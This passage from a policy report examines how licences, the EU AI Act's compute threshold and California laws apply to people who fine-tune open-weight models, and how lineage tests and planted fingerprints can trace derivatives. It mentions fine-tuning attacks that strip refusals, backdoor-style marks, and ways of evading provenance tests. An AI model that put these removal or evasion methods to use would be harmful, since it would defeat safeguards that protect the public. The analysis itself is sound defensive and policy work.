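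A contract claim against Anna could also fail because federal copyright law sometimes overrides state contract law. American courts disagree about whether a contract can forbid people to copy what copyright law lets them copy. A general ban on copying or modifying weights is more vulnerable to this challenge than a ban on a particular harmful use, such as harassment. Bans on training rival models are weaker still, because a court could also reject them as restraints on competition.

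Even if Meta won, it might recover very little. Contract damages normally compensate the party that suffered the breach, but the people who lose money to Ben's scams are not parties to Meta's contract. A court could order Anna to take the model down if Meta could identify her, but it could not retrieve copies that others had already downloaded.

### The case for relying on licences anyway

Contract law works well enough against people who accept a licence directly. Newman and Sawicki (2026) studied the terms of 86 AI tools in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* and note that American courts treat such terms as contracts. They cite Lemley's 2006 finding that every court to consider the question had enforced terms that a user clicked to accept. A developer that requires a click before each official download can therefore expect some legal hold over the first person to modify the model.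 Henderson and Lemley accept that better drafting might make a small portion of responsible-use terms enforceable.

Terms can also change behaviour without being enforceable. Newman and Sawicki cite research showing that void terms may still intimidate people, which they consider a harm to consumers. The same effect could help deter fine-tunes that misalign a model. A company's lawyer who thinks a ban on removing safeguards has a one-in-five chance of being upheld in court may still advise against breaching it, especially if the company has little to gain.

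Other countries may give developers rights that American law doesn't. European law, for example, protects some databases even when their contents have no copyright, which is one reason OpenMDW mentions database rights. It is uncertain whether a file of weights would qualify as a database. Courts in different countries could also rule differently on the same derivative.

Weak enforcement has some benefits. Henderson and Lemley warn that restrictive terms discourage good-faith research and competition, and they would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI to forbid. A ban on removing safety measures also covers researchers who test those measures, unless the developer grants an exception. Researchers are also more likely than scammers to consult a lawyer and be advised to stop.

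### How terms disappear as models spread

Licence terms that should carry over to a model's derivatives are often lost. Laufer and colleagues collected records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and compared the licences of parent models with those of their derivatives. The licence changed in 14.98% of the 320,065 parent–child links.

When derivative models changed licence, they mostly moved to one with fewer restrictions. Laufer and colleagues listed the twenty most common licences in an order such that 84% of the changes moved down the list. Gemma, Llama and RAIL licences were mostly near the top, while permissive licences and those that require modified versions to stay open were mostly near the bottom. When a derivative of a model under the Gemma terms had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which includes Gemma's use restrictions. The researchers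 suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action.

Small losses accumulate over generations. Some families of models on Hugging Face span five generations, with four links from the first to the last. If the licence changed at each link with a probability of 15%, independently of the other links, the chance that it would survive all four unchanged is

0.85⁴ ≈ 0.52

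The real figure will vary by licence, and not every change of licence is a breach. A modifier may have negotiated different terms, or moved from one permissive licence to another while keeping the required notices. But the data leaves out models whose makers did not name the parent, including any who concealed it.

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences further, from training datasets to models and then to applications on GitHub, a code-sharing website. They found conflicts in 17.5% of 79,667 links between datasets and models, so some modifiers also overlook the terms on their training data. Of 362,424 links between models and applications, 128,568 (35.5%) had conflicts. In most of these, an application with a permissive licence used a model with an AI-specific one.

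The 35.5% figure depends heavily on how the researchers defined a conflict. Two existing sets of compatibility rules gave 3.2% and 1.1% for the same stage. Jewitt and colleagues explain that the older rules omit restrictions specific to AI licences, so those figures are probably too low. But their own figure may be too high, because they identified applications by searching code for model names, and such code can download the weights from Hugging Face when it runs. The permissive licence on such an application may cover only its own code and leave the model's licence unchanged.

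Many of the errors are probably careless. Licences can differ even within one family of models. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the 7, 14 and 32 billion parameter versions have Apache licences, but the 3 billion version is for non-commercial use only. Jewitt and colleagues estimate that developers could resolve 86.4% of the conflicts in applications by choosing a suitable licence. A model hub could help by copying the parent model's licence to each declared derivative and asking for a reason before anyone changes it, though this would not stop people who lie about the parent.

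### Takedowns and disputes

No reported court decision has enforced a licence's ban on a harmful fine-tune. When Henderson and Lemley published their draft in 2024, they knew of no model developer that had sought damages or a court order under such terms, though some had suspended accounts. By then, people had used modified versions of Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of others without consent, which its licence prohibits, but no developer had sued them. San Francisco's City Attorney sued the owners of websites that offered such images under California law rather than the model's licence.

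Takedown requests have had mixed results. Meta cited copyright in its requests to remove the leaked LLaMA weights, and some of the people affected contested them. Meta eventually gave up as copies spread, so it was never settled whether Meta owned a copyright in the weights.

A model hub can enforce a licence without waiting for a court. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face removed a model fine-tuned to produce songs in the voice of the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. Hugging Face's staff cited a ban on political uses in the licence of a component used to make the model. This is a rare example of a purpose restriction getting a fine-tune removed, but it also shows a drawback of letting every upstream developer write its own rules, since a ban on political use makes no exception for satire.

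The best-known dispute of 2026 was about attribution. In March the American company Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2. Less than a day later, according to Tech Newsday's *Cursor’s Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation*, a developer noticed an identifier in the service's responses that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K2.5's modified MIT licence requires companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently in commercial products that use it. Cursor reportedly earned more than that, but its product displayed only the name Composer 2.

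Moonshot at first raised concerns about a breach, then confirmed that it had authorised Cursor's use of the model. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor also acknowledged the model's origin, although one of its executives said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base. Public pressure produced an answer within days, without a lawsuit. But Cursor was easy to pressure because it was a known company with customers and had left an identifier in its software. Someone who modifies a model anonymously has no reputation to protect, and identifying a concealed base model usually takes statistical tests. The case also provides no evidence about bans on harmful fine-tunes, since the disputed clause concerned only credit.

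### Whom licences influence

Licences mostly influence organisations that employ lawyers and sell to customers who ask about licensing. TechTarget advises companies to record the licence of every open-weight model they use and have lawyers review any custom terms. A bank that follows this advice may refuse a product built on a derivative model with a mislabelled licence, which gives the seller a reason to label the licence correctly. Investors and acquirers can ask for the same records.

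This checking falls to the people who take licences seriously. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that custom licences often have elaborate restrictions that are hard to interpret. A large company can pay for a legal opinion on whether its medical chatbot breaches a clause about medical advice, but a two-person company may choose a permissively licensed model instead, even if the restricted one is safer. Developers that want their models widely used therefore have a reason to drop restrictions. Nvidia moved from its own terms to OpenMDW, and Dolan believes it wanted a simple licence that would spare it questions from users.

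People who modify a model carelessly may never learn its licence terms. Newman and Sawicki cite a study in which only 0.2% of internet users clicked through to the terms and conditions of the sites they visited. People who modify a model maliciously can ignore its terms, or download a copy that someone else has posted without them. Revoking a licence doesn't stop a downloaded model from working, although California's AI Transparency Act relies on revocation to enforce one of its disclosure rules.

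Licences could do more to prevent carelessness by companies if they required a specific action. None of the five kinds compared here requires modifiers to test whether a model's safeguards still work after fine-tuning. A developer could require anyone who sells a derivative to run a standard set of refusal tests on it and publish the scores next to the original model's. A customer could check compliance without deciding what counts as a harmful purpose, and the tests would catch some of the accidental damage that a list of forbidden uses cannot prevent. Small developers would need the tests to be free and easy to run, and people who share models anonymously would still ignore the requirement.

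## Disclosure and other legal duties of those who modify a model

A statute can require anyone who alters a model and releases the result to test it or disclose the training data. This could include someone who fine-tunes a copy posted without its licence, even though a licence binds, at most, the people who accept it. So far, legislators have put most such duties on the companies that train the largest models, and few people who modify models do enough training to be covered.

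### The one-third rule in the EU

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives duties to the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the European market under their own name. The Act's preamble recognises that people may fine-tune such a model into a new one, but the Act does not specify when they become the new model's provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025, set out when they do.

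The Commission treats a modifier as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the danger of large-scale harm that the Act associates with the most advanced models). Its indicator of such a change is

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original

For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the level above which the Act presumes systemic risk, the one-third threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP, so the threshold is about 800,000 times as high. If each processor performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second and costs an assumed $4 an hour, reaching the threshold would take about 2.3 million processor-hours and cost about $9 million. The attacker in OpenAI's worst-case study had at least $1 million worth of processor time,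 and $1 million would pay for about a tenth of the processor-hours needed.

The rule can also be put in terms of text. Full fine-tuning leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so the parameters cancel out of the usual compute estimate. What remains is

tokens in the modification > ⅓ × tokens in the original training

A modifier of a model pretrained on 10 trillion tokens would have to train it on more than 3.3 trillion.

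Many developers don't publish their training compute. If a modifier can neither find nor estimate the figure, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for the rest. This can be much lower than the usual threshold of a third of the model's actual training compute. The 70-billion-parameter model, pretrained on 10 trillion tokens, took about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so its usual threshold would be 1.4 × 10^24. If the Commission had not classed it as a systemic risk, a modifier who could not find or estimate its compute would face a threshold of 3.3 × 10^22, about 42 times lower.

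The original developer never crosses the threshold by training its own model further, because, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains, training by the developer or on its behalf counts as part of the same model's life. With a hosted model, it can be unclear who modified it, because the customer supplies the data and the provider changes the weights. The Commission decides this case by case and suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor. By that test, a provider that keeps the weights would usually be responsible for a customer's fine-tune. A Tinker customer who downloads the finished model and sells it would have a weaker claim to be only a customer.

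The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. An April 2025 draft set a much lower threshold, about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general-purpose AI guidelines*. A company could have reached that by training a 70-billion-parameter model on about 7 billion tokens. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission gives the one-third figure and expects modifiers to become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus package, but the main changes Mayer Brown (2026) describes concern high-risk AI systems and the marking of AI-generated content.

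### What a qualifying modifier has to disclose

A modifier who crosses the threshold and releases the model in the EU has to document only the modification. The public summary of training data covers only the data used in the modification. The other duties depend on the licence and on whether the original model has systemic risk.

| Duty of a modifier above the threshold | Usual case | Free and open licence | Original has systemic risk |
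|---|---|---|---|
| Document the change for regulators and for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for respecting copyright in the new data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the new training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | No | No | Yes |

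The exemptions for open licences require the modifier to publish the weights and to let anyone use, change and share the model without paying. A research-only licence does not qualify. The Commission accepts proportionate terms that restrict dangerous uses, so a modifier can prohibit weapons work, for example, and still qualify for the exemptions.

Someone who keeps an altered model at home for private experiments has not placed it on the market, so they have none of these duties, however much compute they used. Uploading it to a model hub for download counts as placing it on the market. The original developer keeps its own duties when somebody else becomes a provider, and Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that both may have to comply.

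The Act sets separate duties for AI systems, which are the products companies build around models. These duties do not depend on training compute. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) observes that a system designed for a low-risk purpose can acquire new duties when somebody repurposes it for a high-risk one. A company that turns a general chatbot into a tool for grading school exams could therefore be regulated after a three-hour fine-tune, or after no fine-tune at all. The duties work better against careless product makers than the one-third rule does, although the Omnibus has postponed them. They help less with people who publish an altered model for no particular purpose.

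### Why the Commission chose compute, and what it misses

The Commission chose training compute because it is fairly easy to estimate and it wanted a test that people could apply without expert help. It expects a modification that reaches the threshold to change the model substantially and to use enough new data for the copyright policy and public summary to matter. A relative threshold also treats small and large models alike, because training a larger model on the same text takes more compute. The Commission accepts that few modifications may cross the threshold today and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking".

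But the harm depends more on what the training taught the model than on how much compute it used. Qi and colleagues' ten-example attack on Llama-2-7b-Chat would have used about 25,000 tokens if each example were 500 tokens long. Meta had pretrained the model on 2 trillion, so the attack would have used about one 27-millionth of the compute that the one-third rule requires. Direct editing and merging involve little or no training, so a modifier could repeat them indefinitely without approaching the threshold. Modifications can also accumulate. If five people in succession each add a tenth of the original compute, together they add half, but none of them reaches the one-third threshold.

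A lower threshold would not solve the problem. Even the 2025 draft's threshold was about 700 times the compute used for the 10-million-token fine-tune, and a threshold low enough to cover a ten-example attack would also cover nearly every company that adapts a model.

The alternative is to test how much the model's behaviour has changed. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) describes how to compare a modified model's abilities, or its answers to individual questions, with those of the original. It also considers proxies such as compute and the amount of data. The Commission's research service published the study in a series that, according to the European Commission (2025), informed the guidelines. A behavioural test would easily have detected the ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo. But modifiers would have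 to run the test to learn whether they had any duties. The result would also depend on the questions chosen, and a model whose fault appears only in a certain context could pass.

The Commission holds those who make large modifications responsible for systemic risk because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee what they will do. This implies that the original provider should foresee smaller changes, including the removal of refusals, when it assesses a model with systemic risk. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss is an example of such an assessment. The one-third rule therefore leaves the original developer responsible for assessing most attacks that need little compute, at least for the most advanced models. For less advanced models, neither the developer nor the modifier has a duty to assess systemic risk.

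### California's training-data law

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a summary of their training data online, with no compute threshold. The statute counts anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use as a developer. It defines a substantial modification as a new version or update that materially changes how the system works or performs, and it expressly mentions fine-tuning. A two-person company that fine-tunes an open-weight model and offers it to the public in California may therefore have to disclose the data it used, although it would have no duty under the EU's one-third rule.

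The summary must address twelve topics, according to a court's account of the law reported in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), including where the data came from, the number and kind of data points, whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material, when the developer collected it, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The duty concerns data "used by the developer", so a modifier can reasonably read it as covering the fine-tuning data but not the base model's pretraining data, which the modifier probably knows little about.

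The statute does not specify how large a change has to be before it is material. It is unclear, for example, whether removing a model's refusals qualifies, since this greatly changes its answers to harmful requests but has little effect on most others. It is also uncertain whether somebody who uploads only an adapter has released a "system or service". The law does not count a hospital's medical staff as members of the public, so a hospital that trains a model on discharge letters for its own doctors to use does not have to disclose the details.

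In December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that the company argued training datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public". According to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*, xAI also claimed that the law compels speech in breach of the First Amendment, takes property without compensation and is too vague. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and Jones Walker's *When courts become the regulator* stresses that he did not declare the law constitutional.

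In May, the company asked a federal appeals court to overturn that decision, calling it "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). In July, CAIDP expected a ruling later in the year and said that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply with the law (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, 2026). Announcing a brief in the appeal, the Knight Institute argued that such laws help people make informed decisions about the systems they use (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

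The trade-secret argument may be stronger for some companies that modify models than for xAI. A company that starts from a public model may have only a few thousand carefully written examples to distinguish its product. A vague summary would protect those examples, but customers would learn very little from it. If the summary were detailed enough to reveal a dangerous pattern in the data, it might give a competitor much of what it needed to copy the product.

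### From SB 1047 to the state laws on frontier models

California's legislature tried to regulate derivative models directly with SB 1047, a bill it passed in 2024. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have taken on a developer's duties. That compute threshold is about seven million times the compute of the 10-million-token fine-tune.

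The bill called smaller fine-tunes "covered model derivatives" and required the original developer to take reasonable care that they did not pose an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable harm. Supporters of open weights objected that a developer cannot control what strangers do with a downloaded model. The bill's defenders could answer that the developer can at least predict the obvious changes and can choose not to publish the weights. The duty would have placed little burden on a company that kept its weights private.

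Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a law based on size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. That objection is especially strong for fine-tuning, since a cheap modification can make a model more dangerous without making it larger.

SB 53, which he signed a year later, dropped the concept of derivatives. Its threshold is also 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an existing one, before releasing it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, which must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification, but the law has no comparable requirement for weights they have published.

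Someone who modifies another developer's model will rarely qualify as a frontier developer under SB 53, because the definition depends on the computing that the modifier used or intends to use. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25. The modified model has taken more than 10^26 operations in total, but neither company has used that many, so on a literal reading neither has duties for it under SB 53. A person who spends $4,400 removing a model's refusals has none either.

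New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to be closer to SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it is aimed at companies that train frontier models. The version that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, would also have covered models made by distillation (training on a frontier model's answers) if the computing cost more than $5 million. It would therefore have covered some companies that copied an expensive model's abilities for much less money, but not a hobbyist who trains an adapter.

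### Federal proposals in 2026

Congress had not passed a comparable law by December 2026. For those who modify models, the main question is whether a federal law would replace the state ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, one of the leading bills. Her version would reportedly override only state AI laws that are less strict than the federal one. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes, and she was considering proceeding without him.

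Anthropic has also given members of Congress a bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes as an early, private draft that builds on a framework the company published in June. The framework would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. Few of those who modify models come close to either threshold. The draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. AB 2013 does not obviously fall into any of these categories.

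Under the draft, the Department of Commerce could ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a near-term risk of catastrophe. An order against an open-weight model could be effective if it came before publication. After publication, it would stop the developer from distributing the model but would not stop people from using copies they had already downloaded.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | When a modifier takes on duties | Would a ten-example fine-tune count? |
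|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act guidelines | In use, not binding | More than a third of the original compute | No |
| California AB 2013 | In force, under appeal | A material change to a system offered to the public | Possibly |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | At least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing over $10 million | No, but the original developer had duties for the result |
| California SB 53 | In force | Using more than 10^26 operations | No |
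| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Broadly as in SB 53 | No |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Private draft | Only for the largest developers | No |

### Disclosure when nobody checks the dataset

If a company trained a model on the 6,000 insecure programming answers that Betley's team used, an honest AB 2013 summary would report 6,000 programming tasks with answers, mostly written by a model, with no personal information. A reader would have no idea that the model might recommend hiring a hitman. A summary of a subliminal-learning dataset would be no more revealing. The law requires developers to disclose whether they used synthetic data, but not which model produced it, the fact a reviewer would most need.

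Disclosure has some value even if nobody checks it. A careless modifier who has to describe a dataset may look at it properly for the first time. If researchers later discover that a public dataset is contaminated, they can search the summaries for models trained on it and warn the people responsible. A regulator who can obtain the data may also find it easier to prove that a summary is false than that the modifier intended harm. But most malicious modifiers will lie or release their work anonymously.

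Regulators have so far focused on whether companies publish summaries at all. The Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers, including fines, since 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Some went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries and had not taken part in informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. By then, the duty to publish had applied to new models for a year.

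A regulator could not realistically read every summary if the duty extended to all modifiers. Laufer and colleagues counted 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, and one employee spending ten minutes on each summary would need more than 150 years of full-time work. The regulator could instead check a random sample, but it would need the underlying data to do so. Modifiers could keep a copy of the training file for a few years and publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The data would stay private, and an inspector who later demanded the file could check it against the hash to confirm that it was the one the modifier had declared.

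The hash would not prove that the modifier trained on that file. To test that, an inspector could repeat the training and compare the two models' behaviour, allowing for small random differences. Modifiers would have to disclose their training settings to make this possible. Repeating the pretraining of a large model would cost millions of dollars, but repeating the 10-million-token fine-tune takes less than three processor-hours and costs about $12. This could work for companies that a regulator can find, and spot checks would give them a reason to describe their data truthfully.

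Users would often learn more from test results than from a description of the training data. A customer can act on a report that a model now complies with 40% of harmful requests, up from 2%, without knowing what was in the training file. A modifier could publish these scores without revealing the training examples, so trade secrets are less of a problem. But the scores would miss faults that the tests don't cover.

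### Duties for the developer, the modifier or both

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares three approaches: regulating modifiers directly, making original developers reduce the risks of modification, and adding no new regulation. It focuses on the EU and the UK. Its definition of a downstream developer includes both people who fine-tune a model and people who improve it by building software around it.

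Regulating modifiers directly would put the duty on whoever chose to change the model. Rules could require modifiers to test for new dangerous abilities or report incidents, and a regulator could intervene when the original safeguards had failed. But there are many modifiers around the world, from individuals to large corporations. They may know too little about the original model to recognise a risk, and compliance costs are hardest on the smallest. Williams and colleagues would therefore limit any such rules to modifiers likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level. Identifying those modifiers requires a better criterion than compute.

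Original developers are fewer, richer and better informed than modifiers, so a regulator can supervise them more easily. Developers can limit the changes that a hosted service permits and test what happens when somebody removes the safeguards. Yet they cannot predict every modification, and fear of liability may lead them to forbid useful ones. For open weights, a strict duty to prevent harmful derivatives would in effect ban publication, because a determined modifier can defeat every known safeguard. Such a ban may be right for a model that could help to cause mass casualties, but it would be excessive for one that can do no worse than produce rude text.

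The third approach relies on voluntary guidance and on clarifying how ordinary negligence law applies to modifiers. It costs little and adds no new requirements for small companies. But victims can sue for negligence only after they have been harmed, and they must identify the modifier and show that the fine-tuning caused the harm. Guidance will help a developer building an AI tutor for schools who didn't know that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, but a malicious modifier will ignore it.

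Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now, addressing modification risks in any regulation of original developers, and keeping direct rules for modifiers in reserve. That order made sense in March 2025. The case for direct rules is stronger after GLM-5.3, which modifiers quickly altered and republished. But a rule covering every fine-tune would burden the people who make hundreds of thousands of harmless ones.

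The original developer and the modifier should both have duties, divided according to what each can do. A developer can run a worst-case test before publishing weights, tell modifiers which safeguards are likely to fail and how much compute the original model took to train, and supply a free set of tests. A modifier who sells or publishes a derivative can name the original model, describe the data and method, run those tests and publish the scores. A provider of hosted fine-tuning can do most of this for its customers, because it already has the data and both models.

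The modifier's duties should grow with the abilities of the original model and the number of people who will use the modified version. A student who shares an adapter for a small model might only have to name the original. A company that releases a modified version of a leading hacking model should have to test it first, even if the modification took ten minutes. Private experiments would not have to be disclosed, and researchers could describe a dangerous dataset to a regulator without publishing it.

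This division would mostly affect companies and hobbyists who work under their own names, including many of those who modify models carelessly. It would add little protection against someone who removes a model's refusals and posts the result anonymously. The developer's decision about whether to publish the weights matters more for that person than any legal duty on modifiers.

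## Finding an unapproved fine-tune through lineage tests, model hubs and computing providers

Nobody can enforce a licence or a disclosure law against a fine-tune they have not found. Some altered models are easy to find because their makers advertise them. Others appear under a new name with no mention of the original, or run behind a website that shows only their answers. In those cases, an investigator needs evidence of where the model came from, usually from a lineage test, which checks statistically whether one model derives from another.

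### Comparing two sets of weights

Evidence that one model was fine-tuned from another is strongest when the investigator has both models' weights. Developers set a model's weights to random numbers before training, and traces of those numbers survive in the finished model. Two models trained separately from the start therefore have different weights even if they were trained on the same text, while fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly.

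*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test based on this difference. The null hypothesis, the assumption that the test can reject, is that the two models began from separate random weights.

The test uses the order of a model's hidden units. Each layer has thousands of these units, and each unit has its own row of weights. Their order is arbitrary, because swapping unit 5 and unit 9 along with all their connections leaves the model's answers unchanged. But fine-tuning rarely disturbs the order. Unit 5 of a fine-tuned model should still resemble unit 5 of the original, while its closest match in an unrelated model could be anywhere in the layer. The test has four steps:

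1. For one layer, compare every unit in the first model with every unit in the second, and pair them off so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
2. Measure how well the pairing keeps the units in order. If the layer has h units and unit i is paired with unit π(i), the rank correlation is r = 1 − 6 Σᵢ (π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1)). It equals 1 if every unit pairs with its own number, and is close to 0 if the pairing is random.
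3. Convert r into a p-value, the probability that two unrelated models would give a correlation at least this high.
4. Repeat this for every layer and combine the p-values into one.

Two unrelated models would pair off in perfect order one time in 120 with five units, and about one time in 3.6 million with ten.

The investigator sets the false-positive rate by choosing a cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.001, the test would wrongly link one in 1,000 unrelated pairs of models. This rate holds whatever data the developers used and however they trained the suspect model, provided that the first model's training method treats all hidden units alike, as standard methods do.

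Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 models with the same design as Llama's 7-billion-parameter version. Of the 210 pairs, 69 were related, and the test identified all 69. Some of the p-values were below 10^-307, about the smallest number the software could store. One of the related models was Llemma, which was made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, or 37.5% of its original training. That is more than the one-third threshold in the EU's guidelines, so a modifier could train a model enough to take on a provider's duties and the test could still clearly identify the original. The test did not link two models that the team trained on the same data from different random starting weights.

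Someone who expects the test can defeat this simple version by rearranging a model's weights in a way that doesn't change its answers. A more robust version compares two sets of activations in each layer that someone altering the model would probably have to rearrange together. It also works on models of different designs, and it still detected the link after the team retrained individual layers from scratch. But its false-positive rate is based on experiments with 141 unrelated pairs, not a proof. Neither version detects distillation into a model with fresh starting weights, because the student model learns from the teacher's answers without copying its weights.

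More recent work tries to measure how closely two models are related. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, measured the overall size of the weights in each layer and compared how it changed from the first layer to the last. On more than 110 pairs, this distinguished between unrelated models, models from the same series and models with a shared base. A second measure, based on the directions in which the weights point, detected differences in the amount of data and the method used for later training. An investigator might learn from this that somebody had trained a model heavily, but not what data they used.

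### When only the answers are visible

A company that runs an altered model on its own servers does not have to show anyone the weights. An identifier in Cursor's software revealed that it used Kimi K2.5, but a more careful company would leave no such clue. Without the weights or a clue like this, an investigator has to compare the suspect model's answers with the original's.

In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) tested whether a suspect model was derived from a possible parent. They gave both models short random prompts with no obvious continuation and counted how often the two chose the same next token. Because unrelated models also agree sometimes, they made the same count for a set of control models, and linked the suspect to the parent only if the agreement between the two was significantly higher than with every control.

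Suppose that, on 1,000 prompts, the suspect agrees with the possible parent 600 times and with the closest control 450 times. The standard comparison of two proportions gives

z = (0.60 − 0.45) / √(2 × 0.525 × 0.475 / 1,000) ≈ 6.7

where 0.525 is the average of the two rates. A difference this large would almost never arise by chance. But it could arise for another reason, such as the suspect and the parent both being medical models while the controls are general ones. The choice of controls therefore matters as much as the number of prompts.

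On two collections totaling more than 600 models, the test found 80–90% of the real links, and 90–95% of the links it reported were correct. All the models had 4 billion parameters or fewer.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) looks for mistakes that a suspect model shares with the original. The test gives the original model 3,000 multiple-choice questions and keeps 40 that it gets wrong in a distinctive way. On each of these, the original confidently chooses the same wrong answer even when the options are reordered, and an unrelated model seldom chooses that answer. The test then puts the 40 questions to the suspect model and counts how often it makes the same mistakes.

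The researchers tested this method on 770 pairs from 56 public models, including fine-tuned, merged, compressed and distilled versions. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it found 87.8% of the related pairs, while four older methods, including the one by Nikolić and colleagues, found between 7% and 19%. The gap is partly due to prompt format. When every model received questions in the same plain format, the best older method found 81.6% and the new one found 89.8%. The researchers did not test the method against a company that recognises the questions and changes its model's answers, and they warn against using it as the only basis for enforcement.

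A third approach uses the order of the original model's training data. Models tend to remember text from late in training slightly better than earlier text. If the developer shuffled the data, an unrelated model should not assign higher probability to the later passages. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned models for this pattern. The p-value was at most about 10^-8 in all but six cases. Three of the weakest results came from small models whose fine-tuning had hidden the link but also badly damaged their general ability.

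This test gives an exact false-positive rate, which the other two output tests cannot guarantee. Its drawback is that few developers publish their training data, let alone its order. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers disclose the order of an uncontroversial part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. The test also takes a lot of querying. Their main experiments used between 100,000 and 5 million tokens for each fine-tuned model.

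*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, describes a way to identify a model from the internal pattern associated with refusing requests. The pattern survived ordinary fine-tuning, merging and the addition of adapters. It was vulnerable to attacks that strip out a model's safety training, so an investigator looking for models that no longer refuse requests would need a different test.

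### Marks planted before release

Before publishing a model, a developer can make it easier to recognise by training it to give unusual answers to certain secret prompts. If a suspect service gives the same answers to many of these prompts, it is probably running a copy. Attackers use the same technique to plant backdoors, but here the trained response is harmless.

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, planted 24,576 marks in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters without much loss of ability. They chose answers that made sense but that the model would not normally give. If the developer picks each answer at random from k candidates, tests M marks and counts more than m matches as proof, then

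false-positive rate ≤ exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/k)²)

With k = 3, M = 100 and m = 60, the rate is below one in a million. The bound depends on the developer keeping the random choices secret.

Having thousands of marks is useful because a developer proving a claim in public has to reveal the prompts it uses, and other companies can then block them. A developer could also give each recipient a copy with different marks. If Meta had done this with LLaMA in 2023, it might have identified whose copy reached 4chan, although recipients could have compared copies and tried to remove the differences.

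Nasery and colleagues report that their marks persist after ordinary fine-tuning, but other designs are less durable. In experiments by *KinGuard* (2026), fine-tuning with adapters erased one earlier type of mark and made another unreliable. *FPEdit* (2025) found that, after merging, the marks it tested worked 99–100% of the time when the marked model made up at least 80% of the mixture, but only 58% of the time when it made up 70%. Marks also cannot help trace the many models that developers have already published without them.

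| Evidence | What the investigator needs | Reported result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of hidden units (Zhu and colleagues) | Both sets of weights | Found all 69 related pairs among 210 | Rearranging the weights defeats the simple version |
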